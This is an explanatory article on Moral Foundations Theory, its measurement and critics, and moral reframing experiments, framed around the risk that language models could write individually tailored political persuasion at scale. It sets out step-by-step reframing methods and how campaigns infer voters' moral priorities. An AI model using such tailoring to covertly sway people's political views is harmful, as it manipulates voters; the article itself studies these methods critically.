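# Moral Foundations Theory, Ideologically Tailored Persuasion and the Risk of Automated Political Manipulation

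## What Moral Foundations Theory says and why persuaders took it up

Moral Foundations Theory is an attempt by social psychologists to explain why moralities around the world resemble one another yet differ so sharply. Its central idea is that people judge right and wrong through several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph published the first version in 2004, Haidt and Jesse Graham applied it to politics in 2007, and Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind* popularized it in 2012. Its best-known claim is that in American politics, liberals (the left) rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw on all five concerns more evenly.

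That claim suggested a technique that researchers call moral reframing. Someone who wants conservatives to back a liberal policy, or liberals to back a conservative one, argues for it in the audience's moral terms instead of their own. A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI system that has learned from vast amounts of text to write messages and hold conversations. A human campaign team can afford only a handful of versions of an argument, but a model can write a new one for every recipient, and answer that recipient's objections, at almost no cost.

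### Where the theory came from

For decades, psychologists who studied morality mostly studied justice. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern field, thought that children in every culture progress toward an understanding of fairness, and that loyalty and deference belonged to a stage they should outgrow. Carol Gilligan objected that care was a second, independent part of morality, and Kohlberg eventually agreed. But according to *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), both still took morality to be about how individuals treat one another.

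The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought this described the educated West and little else. From his research in Bhubaneswar, India, he argued that people moralize in three languages: an ethic of autonomy (harm, rights, justice), an ethic of community (duty, respect, loyalty) and an ethic of divinity (purity, sanctity, sin). Atari, Haidt and colleagues recall one of his examples in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023): Brahmins considered it immoral for a son to cut his hair or eat meat in the ten days after his father's death, although nobody suffers if he does.

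Haidt looked for such cases in Brazil, India and the United States. *Of Freedom and Fairness*, his essay from just after the 2012 US elections, describes how he asked people about a family that eats its pet dog after a car has killed it, and about a woman who cuts up her national flag to clean the toilet. Only American college students fully accepted the principle that people may do as they like if they hurt no one. Haidt had expected the countries to differ, but he was surprised that social class mattered more than country. Students at the University of Pennsylvania resembled students in Recife more than they resembled working-class adults a few blocks from their campus.

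Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, then tried to identify the psychological systems underneath this variety. They took five works on human universals, cultural differences and the social life of other primates, and listed the situations that people or chimpanzees react to with approval or disapproval. Then they counted how many of the works mentioned each one. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity because of research on disgust. They mentioned loyalty only in a footnote, as the best candidate for a fifth system, and Haidt and Graham (2007) added it as the fifth in *When Morality Opposes Justice*.

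The list therefore came from reading and from judging which concerns had a plausible evolutionary explanation, not from measuring a population's moral views and finding five clusters. The theory's creators are open about this and about the list being provisional. In 2013 Graham and colleagues predicted that it would need changes within several years, and said that the true number of foundations might be 5, 27, 74 or 122, as long as it was more than one.

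### The four claims

Graham and colleagues boil the theory down to four claims and accept that it falls if any of them does.

One claim of Moral Foundations Theory is pluralism, the idea that people have several moral concerns. Human ancestors faced recurring social problems, such as raising helpless children and dealing with cheats, and a mind with a specialized response to each would have done better than one with a single all-purpose moral faculty.

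Another is that these concerns are partly innate. "Innate" here means only "organized in advance of experience", like a first draft that life goes on to revise. The theory's creators like to illustrate this with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. After watching one video of an adult monkey recoiling from a toy snake, they feared it too, but a video of an adult recoiling from flowers did not make them fear flowers. Evolution had prepared the monkeys to learn one fear and not the other, and the theory's creators think children are likewise readier to learn revenge than to learn to love their enemies.

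Culture then shapes how these innate tendencies develop. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods throughout her childhood, and as an adult she will start to bow without thinking when she meets a respected politician. A girl in a secular American household is born just as ready to notice rank, but without this practice she may grow up distrusting authority.

The remaining claim is that intuition comes before reasoning. Kohlberg asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife. According to Haidt and Joseph, most people know their answer within a second or two and search for arguments only when someone asks them to explain. On this account, people reason mainly to defend their judgment to others.

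Intuitionism and pluralism together suggest a way to persuade people. If judgment follows intuition, a better argument may do little until the listener's intuitions have shifted. If there are several kinds of intuition, a speaker who has failed by appealing to one can try another.

### The foundations and their two groups

The table lists each foundation, the ancient problem that may have produced it, and a present-day violation. The violations come from short scenarios by Clifford and colleagues that psychologists use to measure moral concerns. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* quotes these scenarios.

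| Foundation | Problem behind it | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting vulnerable children | A woman remarks loudly on how fat another woman looks in her jeans |
| Fairness | Gaining from cooperation without falling for cheats | A boy jumps the line because his friend works there |
| Loyalty | Holding a coalition together | The US ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are |
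| Authority | Getting along within a hierarchy | An employee tries to undercut all the boss's ideas in front of colleagues |
| Sanctity (or purity) | Avoiding infectious disease | A morgue worker eats pizza off a corpse |

The morgue is an unusual setting, but milder cases are common in rules about food and sex. A foundation's current triggers can be very different from the problem it originally addressed. If the theory is right, the care foundation evolved to make parents respond to their own child's distress, but baby seals and cartoon characters now trigger it too. This looseness is useful to people who write messages because they can attach a new topic to an old concern.

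In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) sorted the five foundations into two groups. Care and fairness are the *individualizing* foundations because they concern the welfare and rights of individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are the *binding* foundations because they concern holding a group together through duty, deference and self-control. They see both as ways to keep selfishness in check, individualizing moralities by teaching people to respect one another's rights and binding moralities by fitting people into roles and institutions.

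In 2012 Haidt proposed a sixth foundation, liberty, to cover the resentment people feel toward anyone who dominates them. The matching scenario is a man who forbids his wife to wear clothes he has not approved. Liberty was proposed partly because the original five foundations described libertarians poorly. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, Iyer, Koleva and colleagues (2012) surveyed 11,994 self-identified libertarians online and found that they endorsed individual liberty more strongly than liberals or conservatives did, and every other moral principle more weakly. Liberty remains a candidate foundation and has not been added to the theory's standard questionnaire.

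Fairness was harder to define, because people use the word to mean both equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where rewards match what people put in. In Haidt's online data, 30 percent of "very liberal" respondents agreed that all employees in a job category should get the same pay regardless of productivity, compared with 3 percent of "very conservative" respondents. In 2023 Atari and colleagues, working with data from 25 populations, split fairness into two foundations and built a revised survey, the MFQ-2, to measure them separately. They stress that a person can want both to reward merit and to reduce inequality, so the two foundations are not opposite ends of one scale.

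Most existing research uses the older list of five foundations, so a "fairness" score or message in an older study may refer to either equality or proportionality. A campaigner who promises conservatives a fair tax system, and means equal shares, is not addressing what they mean by fairness.

### The political claim

Haidt and Graham made the boldest version of the claim when they wrote that justice is half of morality for liberals and one fifth of it for conservatives. They added in a footnote that this was a way of counting concepts, and that fairness might still be the most important concern in a conservative's everyday judgments. The standard wording comes from Graham and colleagues, who wrote in 2009 that liberals build their moral systems primarily on care and fairness, while conservatives build theirs more evenly on all five foundations. The claim changes slightly when fairness is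 split into equality and proportionality. In *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, Atari and Haidt write that the left puts care and especially equality first, conservatives treat all six foundations as important, and both sides value proportionality.

Haidt and Graham originally claimed that conservatives share every moral concern liberals have, and hold others that liberals often fail to recognize as moral at all. Popular summaries tend to drop "more evenly" and describe liberals and conservatives as having no values in common. Haidt and Graham also limited their claim to places like the United States. Socialist movements have put the group above the individual, and libertarians, whom Americans usually place on the right, care little for loyalty, authority or sanctity.

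### From description to campaign advice

The theory's developers insist that they are describing moralities, not recommending any, but they offered practical advice from the start. Haidt and Joseph ended their 2004 essay by suggesting that supporters of gay marriage talk to conservatives about order, stability and lifelong commitment. They thought this might change more minds than the familiar argument from rights and fairness, though they had no experiment to cite.

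Three years later Haidt and Graham gave the same advice to their own profession. They reviewed four years of abstracts in the journal *Social Justice Research* and found that 78 percent of the articles were closely related to fairness, while only one mentioned purity. They warned that researchers who wrote this way could not persuade an electorate whose moral motives they did not understand. They also asked whether appeals for liberal causes that pressed "emotional buttons" of loyalty, authority and purity would win over moderates where the usual appeals had failed.

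According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* of *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt thinks conservatives have a built-in advantage in moral persuasion because they can appeal to a wider range of intuitions. Liberals who believed this had a reason to learn the moral language they lacked. The US think tank Demos also drew on Haidt's account of intuition in its *Introduction* to a paper on political communication, but cautioned that most Americans find some appeal in the values of both camps.

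By July 2016 the advice was openly partisan. In *How the Democrats Can Use Moral Foundations Theory Against Trump*, Haidt (2016) compares the mind to a small rider (conscious reasoning) on a large elephant (all automatic mental processes). He argues that a campaign must speak to the elephant first, so the Democrats should hold off on rebutting Donald Trump's promises and tell voters that he cheats his business partners (fairness), sides with an adversary (loyalty), brings chaos (authority) and degrades the presidency (sanctity). One reader complained in a comment under the post that Haidt had turned from social psychologist into spin doctor.

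The theory describes what people care about, but it doesn't show that mentioning those things will change their minds on taxes or marriage, as this advice assumes. People may see through the attempt or already hold a view too firm for a paragraph to shift, so only an experiment can settle whether the advice works.

Such experiments test messages like the following. Suppose a city wants more households to recycle. It could write:

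*Plastic we throw away ends up in rivers, where birds and turtles choke on it. A minute of sorting can spare a living creature a slow and painful death.*

Or it could write:

*Plastic we throw away fouls the rivers and soil that were handed down to us clean. A minute of sorting helps keep our land pure and free of filth.*

Both versions make the same request and state the same fact about rivers, but the first appeals to care by presenting the waste as cruelty, and the second appeals to sanctity by presenting it as contamination. Changing a message to fit its audience is called tailoring. The city might tailor to a group by sending the sanctity version to conservative neighborhoods, or it might choose a version for each resident using data about that resident, which is called personalization.

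### How to read a persuasion experiment

To test whether the sanctity version works, experimenters randomly assign what each participant reads. One group, the control group, reads nothing or something irrelevant. Random assignment is needed because people who happened to read the message on their own may already have been keener on recycling. With enough participants, it makes the groups alike on average in everything except the message, so any later difference in opinion beyond what chance would produce was caused by the message.

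Suppose people then rate their support for a recycling law from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50, a group that read one generic message averages 54, and a group that read tailored messages averages 55. The generic message has an effect of 4 points and the tailored messages an effect of 5, so tailoring itself added 1 point. A headline that credits tailoring with all 5 points is wrong, because 5 is the difference from the control group, not from the group that read the generic message. This mistake is easy to make when a study has no generic message. An effect of 4 points also doesn't mean that 4 percent of people changed sides, since everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a lot.

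Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average:

$$d = \frac{\text{average with message} - \text{average without}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If the standard deviation is 25 points, the generic message has an effect of 4/25, or 0.16 standard deviations, and tailoring adds 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

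Detecting small differences also takes many people. With the same spread of answers and the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, an experiment needs about 600 people per group to detect a difference of 4 points, and nearly 10,000 per group to detect a difference of 1 point. A study of a few hundred people can therefore be large enough to show that a message works better than no message, but too small to show whether tailoring added anything.

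If conservatives prefer the sanctity version of the recycling appeal, it may just be better written. Testing this requires giving both versions to both liberals and conservatives. If the sanctity version does better with everyone, the city should send it to everyone. The case for tailoring holds only if one version's advantage over the other depends on who is reading.

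## How strongly moral priorities follow political ideology

A campaign that knows only a voter's political leaning has to guess that voter's moral priorities. The accuracy of that guess is limited by how strongly moral priorities follow political leaning, and most of what psychologists know about this relationship comes from one short survey.

### From answers to scores

Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ, 2008) has two parts. In the first, people rate how relevant 15 considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). "Whether or not someone was cruel" is a care item, and "Whether or not someone did something disgusting" is a purity item. In the second part, people rate how much they agree, again from 0 to 5, with 15 statements that are more specific, such as the authority item "Respect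 for authority is something all children need to learn." Two extra questions, which don't count toward the score, check whether people are paying attention. One asks whether it matters morally that someone was good at math.

Each foundation gets six answers, three from each part. The self-scoring sheet adds them up to a total between 0 and 30, and researchers often divide by six to get a mean between 0 and 5. Ruth, an invented respondent, is a retired nurse who goes to church and votes conservative.

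| Foundation | Relevance answers | Judgment answers | Total | Mean | Average US moderate's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 2 | 24 | 4.0 | 20.2 |
| Fairness | 3, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 1 | 20 | 3.3 | 20.5 |
| Loyalty | 2, 3, 3 | 4, 2, 3 | 17 | 2.8 | 16.0 |
| Authority | 3, 2, 3 | 5, 2, 3 | 18 | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| Purity | 3, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 4 | 21 | 3.5 | 12.6 |

Ruth's highest score is for care, but her purity score stands out by far the most, at 8.4 points above the average moderate's. A persuader could reasonably use the same 30 answers to write to her about suffering, because care is her highest score, or about purity, because that score most sets her apart from other people.

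### The gap in large samples

Graham and colleagues compared liberals and conservatives in four ways and each time found the difference that the theory predicts. They asked people to rate the relevance of abstract concerns, as in the first part of the MFQ, to judge moral statements and scenarios, and to say how much money they would want for breaking a taboo, such as kicking a dog in the head. They also counted words linked to each foundation in sermons from liberal (Unitarian) and conservative (Southern Baptist) churches. The sermons are useful evidence because the preachers weren't answering a psychologist's questions, although sermons show what preachers choose to say and not how their congregations judge.

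Much of the early survey data came from YourMorals.org, a website where volunteers take the questionnaire and see how they compare with others. These volunteers may not resemble the wider population, so Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, ran a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. They compared 89 samples totalling 33,804 people from outside the website with 192,870 people from the website. Moral priorities followed political ideology in both groups, but more strongly among the website's visitors, partly because they were more interested in politics.

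The gap between liberals and conservatives also differed between White and Black respondents. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kivikangas reported that among Black and Hispanic respondents who were not very invested in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ on the foundations. A campaign therefore could not use these voters' ideology to choose moral language for them.

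The results also depended on which political labels were used. People who placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative differed mostly in how much they valued loyalty, authority and sanctity. When people placed themselves from left to right, as most Europeans do, they differed more on care and fairness. Kivikangas thinks this is because people outside the United States associate "liberal" and "conservative" with social issues and "left" and "right" with economic ones.

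More than half of those samples came from the United States and very few from outside the West. Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, pooled 175 samples with 96,851 people from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. He reports correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means that ideology does not help predict a person's score. A positive *r* here means that people further to the right score higher. The link was weakest for care (−0.15) and strongest for authority (0.39), in the directions the theory predicts. It was stronger in individualistic countries and weaker in traditional ones. Unlike Kivikangas and colleagues, he found no significant difference between the two kinds of label.

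These figures also have a weakness, because the correlations varied with the source of the sample and the survey used. Most were stronger in samples from YourMorals.org, an American site where people from countries such as Latvia and Morocco answered in English. After adjusting for other differences between samples, Castilla-Estévez found that the correlation with authority was about 0.17 higher, and the correlation with purity about 0.20 higher, when researchers used the 30-item MFQ rather than another moral foundations scale. This suggests that the scales don't all measure the same thing equally well.

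Haidt and his colleagues have acknowledged faults in the MFQ. Answers to the items for one foundation should rise and fall together, which psychologists check with a coefficient called alpha that should be at least 0.70. Atari and colleagues note that the MFQ's scales often fall below this in diverse samples, and that the care and fairness scales perform especially poorly outside the West. In an earlier test of the short version in 27 countries, response patterns differed so much between countries that their average scores could not be meaningfully compared.

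Their replacement, the MFQ-2, drops the relevance items and has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations, since equality and proportionality now count separately. People rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them, and a foundation's score is again the mean of its six answers. The team built and tested it in three studies. According to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), purity varied most between cultures, and people in less Western and less wealthy societies endorsed it more. Women scored higher on equality and purity, and men on proportionality, loyalty and authority. In the last study, with 1,410 people in the United States, Canada and India, MFQ-2 scores correlated strongly with scores on the old questionnaire and predicted other traits better.

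The new survey is more reliable and works in more places, but it still relies on people describing their own morality, which is what critics of the MFQ object to most.

### Concrete cases instead of principles

Moral Foundations Theory holds that people judge first and find their reasons afterward, so asking them to report their reasons is an odd way to test it. When the MFQ's developers validated the survey in 2011, they warned that relevance ratings are "self-theories" that may not match how someone judges. A conservative might rate authority as highly relevant because conservatives are expected to respect it. The items are also vague. "A lack of respect for authority" may make one reader think of a child talking back and another of a soldier refusing an order.

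Two political scientists tried to get closer to people's intuitions by having them compare specific acts. They used 74 short scenarios written by Clifford and colleagues, each describing an everyday violation of one foundation without overt political content. There were 26 for care, 14 for authority, 13 for loyalty, 12 for fairness and 9 for sanctity. In February 2022, the polling company YouGov showed random pairs to nationally representative samples of 2,375 Americans and 1,598 Britons. In one pair, a man lied about how many days he had taken off work, and another man punished his dog by leaving it out in the rain. Each respondent judged six pairs, either picking the act that was "more wrong" or answering that the two were about the same. In April 2023, another 2,321 Americans compared pairs of MFQ items in the same way.

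To turn these choices into a ranking, the researchers used a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which can also rank chess players from the results of their games. Each violation *j* has a severity, written α. The chance that people call it worse than another violation, *j′*, depends only on the difference between the two severities:

$$\log\frac{P(j \text{ is worse than } j')}{P(j' \text{ is worse than } j)} = \alpha_j - \alpha_{j'}$$

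If the severities are equal, the odds are even. If *j* is 1 unit more severe, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, which means that 73 percent of people who choose between the two pick *j*. (The full model also has cutpoints that allow for "about the same".) The researchers then split each severity into two parts:

$$\alpha_j = \mu_{f(j)} + \nu_j$$

Here μ is the average severity of violations of that foundation, and ν is how much more or less severe this particular act is than that average. Finally, they estimated the severities separately for people on the left and on the right and calculated the correlation between the two lists. If the two sides had incompatible moral intuitions, the correlation would be near zero or negative.

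Agreement between left and right about the acts was 0.91 in the United States and 0.94 in Britain. For the MFQ items it was only 0.37, with a wide margin of uncertainty that just included zero. Americans who called themselves strongly liberal still agreed closely with those who called themselves strongly conservative about the acts (0.82), but hardly at all about the MFQ items (0.05). Agreement about the acts was lowest between the strongly left and the strongly right in Britain, at 0.63. Between Trump and Biden voters it was 0.95.

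The results for whole foundations were similar. With MFQ items, the experiment reproduced the familiar gap between liberals and conservatives. With concrete acts, the differences over care and authority shrank, and the difference over sanctity disappeared. Liberals and conservatives also barely differed over fairness, although many of the fairness vignettes are about proportionality, which both sides value. Only the difference over loyalty was about as large as it was with MFQ items, but conservatives still thought the loyalty violations were less serious, on average, than the violations of care, fairness or sanctity.

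The correlation of 0.91 may somewhat overstate how much the two sides agree. The vignettes ranged from trivial to revolting, a much wider range than the MFQ items had in importance, and almost everyone ranks very different cases in the same order. That raises the correlation even if people disagree about the cases in between. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the differences between ideological groups were themselves smaller for most foundations. The researchers also deliberately left out political topics, since views on something like abortion may come from a person's party. Their results therefore can't rule out that the two sides have different intuitions about such topics. Clifford's own survey of 416 younger Americans had found a strong link between ideology and sanctity in the same sort of vignettes. The researchers attributed this mainly to that survey's smaller, unrepresentative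 sample and different format.

Other studies have reached similar conclusions. Johnston, Ciuk and Lopez (2025), in *Competing moral minds*, reviewed the MFQ's problems and used two alternative methods in six tests with American adults. The moral differences between left and right were smaller than on the MFQ. Frimer, Biesanz and colleagues (2013), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Common Moral Foundations When Making Moral Judgments*, asked 100 experts to assess how 40 influential people had affected each foundation, then asked 177 liberal and conservative professors to rate those people. Both groups relied on common foundations. Professors are not typical voters, but they probably have more developed ideologies than most people.

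None of this shows that the difference is zero. *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* (Dolan, 2025) reports that psychologists in Portugal found that people of different ideologies also differ in which value they put first when two conflict. The MFQ may also measure something useful to a persuader even if it measures intuitions badly. A line like "keep our land pure" is closer to a questionnaire item than to a scenario about a man eating pizza off a corpse. If liberals and conservatives differ mainly in the moral language they like to use about themselves, a message written in that language could still appeal more to one side. But it would work by appealing to how people present themselves, so the theory's explanation of its effect would be wrong.

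In the vignettes, the foundation that an act violated explained only 31 percent of the variation in severity in the United States and 38 percent in Britain. The rest came from the particular act, so a message that appeals to the foundation its audience favors may still do worse than one with a more vivid example from another foundation.

### Whether morality drives politics or politics drives morality

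If moral intuitions help cause political views, as the theory holds, moral foundations should be fairly stable, changes in them should come before changes in politics, and they should be partly heritable. Smith, Alford and colleagues, in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), tested all three predictions on Australian twins who answered moral and political questions around 2008 and again around 2010. Researchers can estimate heritability from twins because identical twins, who share all their genes, should resemble each other more on a heritable trait than fraternal twins, who share about half.

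All three results went against the theory. People's foundation scores changed a good deal between the two surveys, these shifts explained little of the change in their political attitudes, and there was little evidence that the scores were heritable.

Haidt had reviewed an earlier draft of the paper for another journal, and he published that review, *Are moral foundations heritable? Probably* (Haidt, 2016), when the paper came out. He praises the design but says the measurement ruined it. The first survey had only two items per foundation, and three of the ten were so poor that the MFQ's developers had dropped them. When Haidt tested the same ten items on a database of 28,596 people, the average alpha fell from 0.74 with the full scales to 0.53, and the average correlation with ideology fell from 0.45 to 0.29. Ideology had a 23-item scale, so he argues that the study measured it much better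 than it measured the foundations.

Smith and colleagues had defended the two-item scales by showing that they correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with four-item versions. But the four-item versions contained the same two items. When Haidt filled four columns with random digits, the average of the first two columns correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four.

This objection to Smith and colleagues' conclusion is convincing, but it isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion. Haidt's main reason for thinking the foundations are heritable is that nearly every other aspect of personality is. He also rejects one of the three predictions, at least for small changes. He argues that someone who comes home from a poor country a little more compassionate won't necessarily change parties, because ideology is a social identity that people hold on to. That seems true, but it makes the causal claim harder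 to test, since a change in moral foundations with no change in politics no longer counts against it.

Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith followed up with more data in *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019). Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape person's morals* describes three samples: more than a thousand participants in the American National Election Studies, over 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans from the online work platform Mechanical Turk. The researchers measured both morality and politics more than once, so they could check whether people's earlier moral scores predicted their later politics or the reverse. Ideology predicted moral foundations two or three times better than moral foundations predicted ideology, and political attitudes were also more stable than moral scores.

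Some of Haidt's objection also applies here. A noisy measure is worse at predicting anything, so if the researchers measured the foundations less precisely than ideology, the foundations would look like the weaker cause even if they weren't. Prediction over time also doesn't prove causation, because a third factor such as a religious conversion could change people's politics first and their morality later. Still, Hatemi and colleagues used several samples, and the one-sided result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which intuitions are the main cause of ideology. Hatemi and colleagues don't dispute that morality and ideology are correlated.

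Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, tested whether liberals and conservatives answer moral questions differently because they have different groups in mind. A conservative who agrees that people should respect authority may be thinking of police officers, and might feel differently about environmental inspectors. In two experiments with 958 people, the researchers changed the groups that the questions were about. The effect of ideology depended on the target group, so at least part of the apparent difference in moral values is a preference for one's own side.

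Whether moral priorities shape political ideology or follow from it matters a great deal for the idea that moral language can change someone's politics, though it may not matter much to a persuader who only wants to know which words conservatives like. If a conservative endorses authority because it goes with being a conservative, an appeal to authority on behalf of a liberal policy may stop working once the reader notices that liberals support it.

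### Shared concern about harm, different victims

The psychologist Kurt Gray thinks there are no separate foundations to appeal to. In his theory of dyadic morality, an act seems wrong to liberals and conservatives alike when someone appears to be intentionally harming someone or something else. SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, which comes from Gray's lab, argues that psychologists invented "purity" because of their own politics. Liberal researchers think sexual and religious taboos protect nobody, so they look for some other reason why people condemn breaking them. Conservatives who condemn breaking these taboos believe it does damage. After Gray's lab made this case in the *New York Times*, a Southern Baptist preacher wrote to thank them for recognizing that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful.

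Womick, Kubin and colleagues, including Gray, argue in *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) that people who all care about harm disagree so much because they make different assumptions about who is vulnerable. Their twelve studies focus on four kinds of potential victim: the environment, marginalized groups, powerful people such as police officers and executives, and the divine. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* that liberals rated the environment and marginalized groups as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. Even at the extremes, both sides rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs, but the gap was smaller on the far right than on the far left, where people saw CEOs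 as almost impossible to harm.

In the study most relevant to Moral Foundations Theory, researchers compared the two accounts by asking 484 people about eight contentious issues and measuring both their moral foundations and their assumptions of vulnerability. On issues involving the environment and marginalized groups, assumptions of vulnerability predicted people's positions much better than their moral foundations did. This comparison may be unfair, because a question about how vulnerable immigrants are is already close to a question about immigration policy, while a question about loyalty is not. A further study with 403 people partly answers that objection, because it described the four kinds of victim only in abstract terms and still found the same political divide.

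The team also ran an experiment in which 506 people read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Those who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less harshly, and those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more harshly. So perceptions of vulnerability can change a moral judgment, at least briefly and in a story about strangers.

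The samples were American and mostly White, and the theory may define "harm" too broadly. If harm includes damage to a flag or to God, it's hard to think of a moral complaint that wouldn't count as a complaint about harm, and the two theories may be describing the same differences under different names. Brain scans provide some evidence for keeping several foundations. When 64 people judged moral vignettes in a scanner, violations of every foundation engaged a shared set of regions, but each foundation also had its own distinguishable pattern of activity. This fits the idea that people have several moral concerns that rely partly on the same brain processes, though the distinct patterns could also reflect the vignettes' different subjects.

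The two accounts give persuaders different advice. To win over a conservative on recycling, someone who follows Moral Foundations Theory would describe plastic waste as contamination, while someone who follows Gray would still appeal to harm but look for a more convincing victim. Conservatives in the early studies saw fetuses as especially vulnerable, so the message might be about the plastic in pregnant women's drinking water. Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, says in University at Buffalo's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) that efforts to reduce political conflict may do better by addressing perceptions of vulnerability than by trying to change people's values. An experiment that used only the contamination message could not distinguish the two theories, because contamination also has victims.

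### What a party label reveals about one person

Assuming for now that the questionnaire scores are accurate, how much does a campaign learn about someone's moral priorities from knowing that they are conservative?

Imagine two groups whose scores on a foundation follow the normal, bell-shaped curve. Each group has a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are *d* apart. Pick one person at random from each. The difference between their scores will average *d*. Because the two scores vary independently, their variances add up to 2, so the difference has a standard deviation of √2. The person from the higher-scoring group therefore comes out ahead with probability

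$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations from the mean. If *d* is 0.5, a medium difference by the usual rule of thumb, the answer is about 64 percent. If *d* is 1, it is 76 percent. With no difference at all it would be 50 percent.

Most published studies give a correlation with ideology and not a *d*. One way to convert it is to compare people one standard deviation to the right of the average ideology with people one standard deviation to the left. These are people with definite views: someone in the first group is further right than about 84 percent of the population. If the relationship is a straight line, the difference between them is

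$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

The table shows the results of applying both formulas to two sets of correlations. The first set is Castilla-Estévez's, from outside the United States. The second comes from the database, mostly of Americans, that Haidt used in his reply to Smith and colleagues. Each percentage is the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring side outscores a random member of the other.

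| Foundation | Side that scores higher | *r*, outside US | *d* | Chance | *r*, Haidt's database | *d* | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Liberals | −0.15 | 0.31 | 59% | −0.29 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Fairness | Liberals | −0.24 | 0.50 | 64% | −0.43 | 0.94 | 75% |
| Loyalty | Conservatives | 0.28 | 0.59 | 66% | 0.43 | 0.94 | 75% |
| Authority | Conservatives | 0.39 | 0.84 | 72% | 0.55 | 1.30 | 82% |
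| Purity | Conservatives | 0.36 | 0.78 | 71% | 0.54 | 1.27 | 82% |

The figures from Haidt's database are probably too high for the general public. Haidt contrasts the database with nationally representative samples, so its figures are likely inflated in the way Kivikangas and colleagues found among website volunteers. Both sets of figures also come from questionnaires and, if Johnston and colleagues are right, overstate the moral difference itself. Real scores don't follow a perfect normal distribution either, since many people score near the top of the care scale. The percentages are still good enough to show roughly how large the differences are.

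A campaign usually addresses one voter at a time. Suppose it assumes that every conservative cares a lot about purity, meaning that they score above the midpoint between the two group averages. It will be right with probability Φ(*d*/2), which is 65 percent with the correlation from outside the United States and 74 percent with Haidt's, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The label helps, but the campaign would still misjudge 26 to 35 percent of these conservatives, even though they have clear views. For people only half a standard deviation from the center, *d* is half as large and the 65 percent drops to 58.

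A more basic problem with the guess is that a conservative who cares more about purity than a liberal does may still care more about something else. The average moderate American scores 20.2 for care and 12.6 for purity. If we assume that scores on both scales have a standard deviation of 6 points and use the high correlations in Haidt's database, a conservative one standard deviation to the right of center would score on average about 15.8 for purity and 18.4 for care. This fits what Kivikangas wrote for SPSP, that people in almost all political groups agree that morality is above all about not harming others.

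Ruth, the retired nurse, is such a case. A campaign that went by her vote would send her the purity message, and her purity score is unusually high, but she put care first in her own answers. Campaigns that rely on the stereotype may be less persuasive. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Red, blue, and morally alike* that moral reframing of climate change works when persuaders don't make incorrect assumptions about their audience.

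## How moral reframing works and what the first experiments found

A persuader who thinks they know what an audience cares about still has to connect those concerns to a policy. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews a decade of research on such attempts. Matthew Feinberg of the University of Toronto and Robb Willer of Stanford ran many of the early experiments, including one from 2015 that shows the technique step by step.

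1. Choose a position that the audience tends to reject. Here the position was high military spending and the audience was liberals.
2. Decide which concern the audience ranks high. For liberals the theory suggests care or fairness, and Feinberg and Willer chose fairness, in the sense of equality.
3. Find a link between the position and the concern that is true or at least plausible. They argued that the military gives disadvantaged people a way out of poverty and a chance at equal standing.
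4. Write the argument in the vocabulary of that concern. They used words such as "equal" and "inequality" from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, a list of words associated with each foundation, and checked with test readers that the article came across as being about fairness.
5. Compare it with an argument in the terms that supporters of the position normally use. Their other article, of similar length and style, praised the military for uniting Americans and keeping their country the greatest in the world.

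Finding the link is the hard part. Feinberg and Willer note that a reframed message can fail because the link is unconvincing or because other arguments in the text overshadow it. The writer can also choose the right foundation but appeal to an interpretation of it that the audience doesn't favor. In one charity experiment they review, liberals were more likely to donate after an appeal to fairness as equality, while an appeal to fairness as proportionality worked better on conservatives.

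### Why a reframed argument might persuade

Feinberg and Willer think moral reframing works mainly because readers see a match between the argument and their own values. Moral convictions are central to how people see themselves, so an argument based on one is hard to dismiss even when its conclusion is unwelcome. For example, a liberal who cares about inequality can't easily dismiss the claim that the army reduces it.

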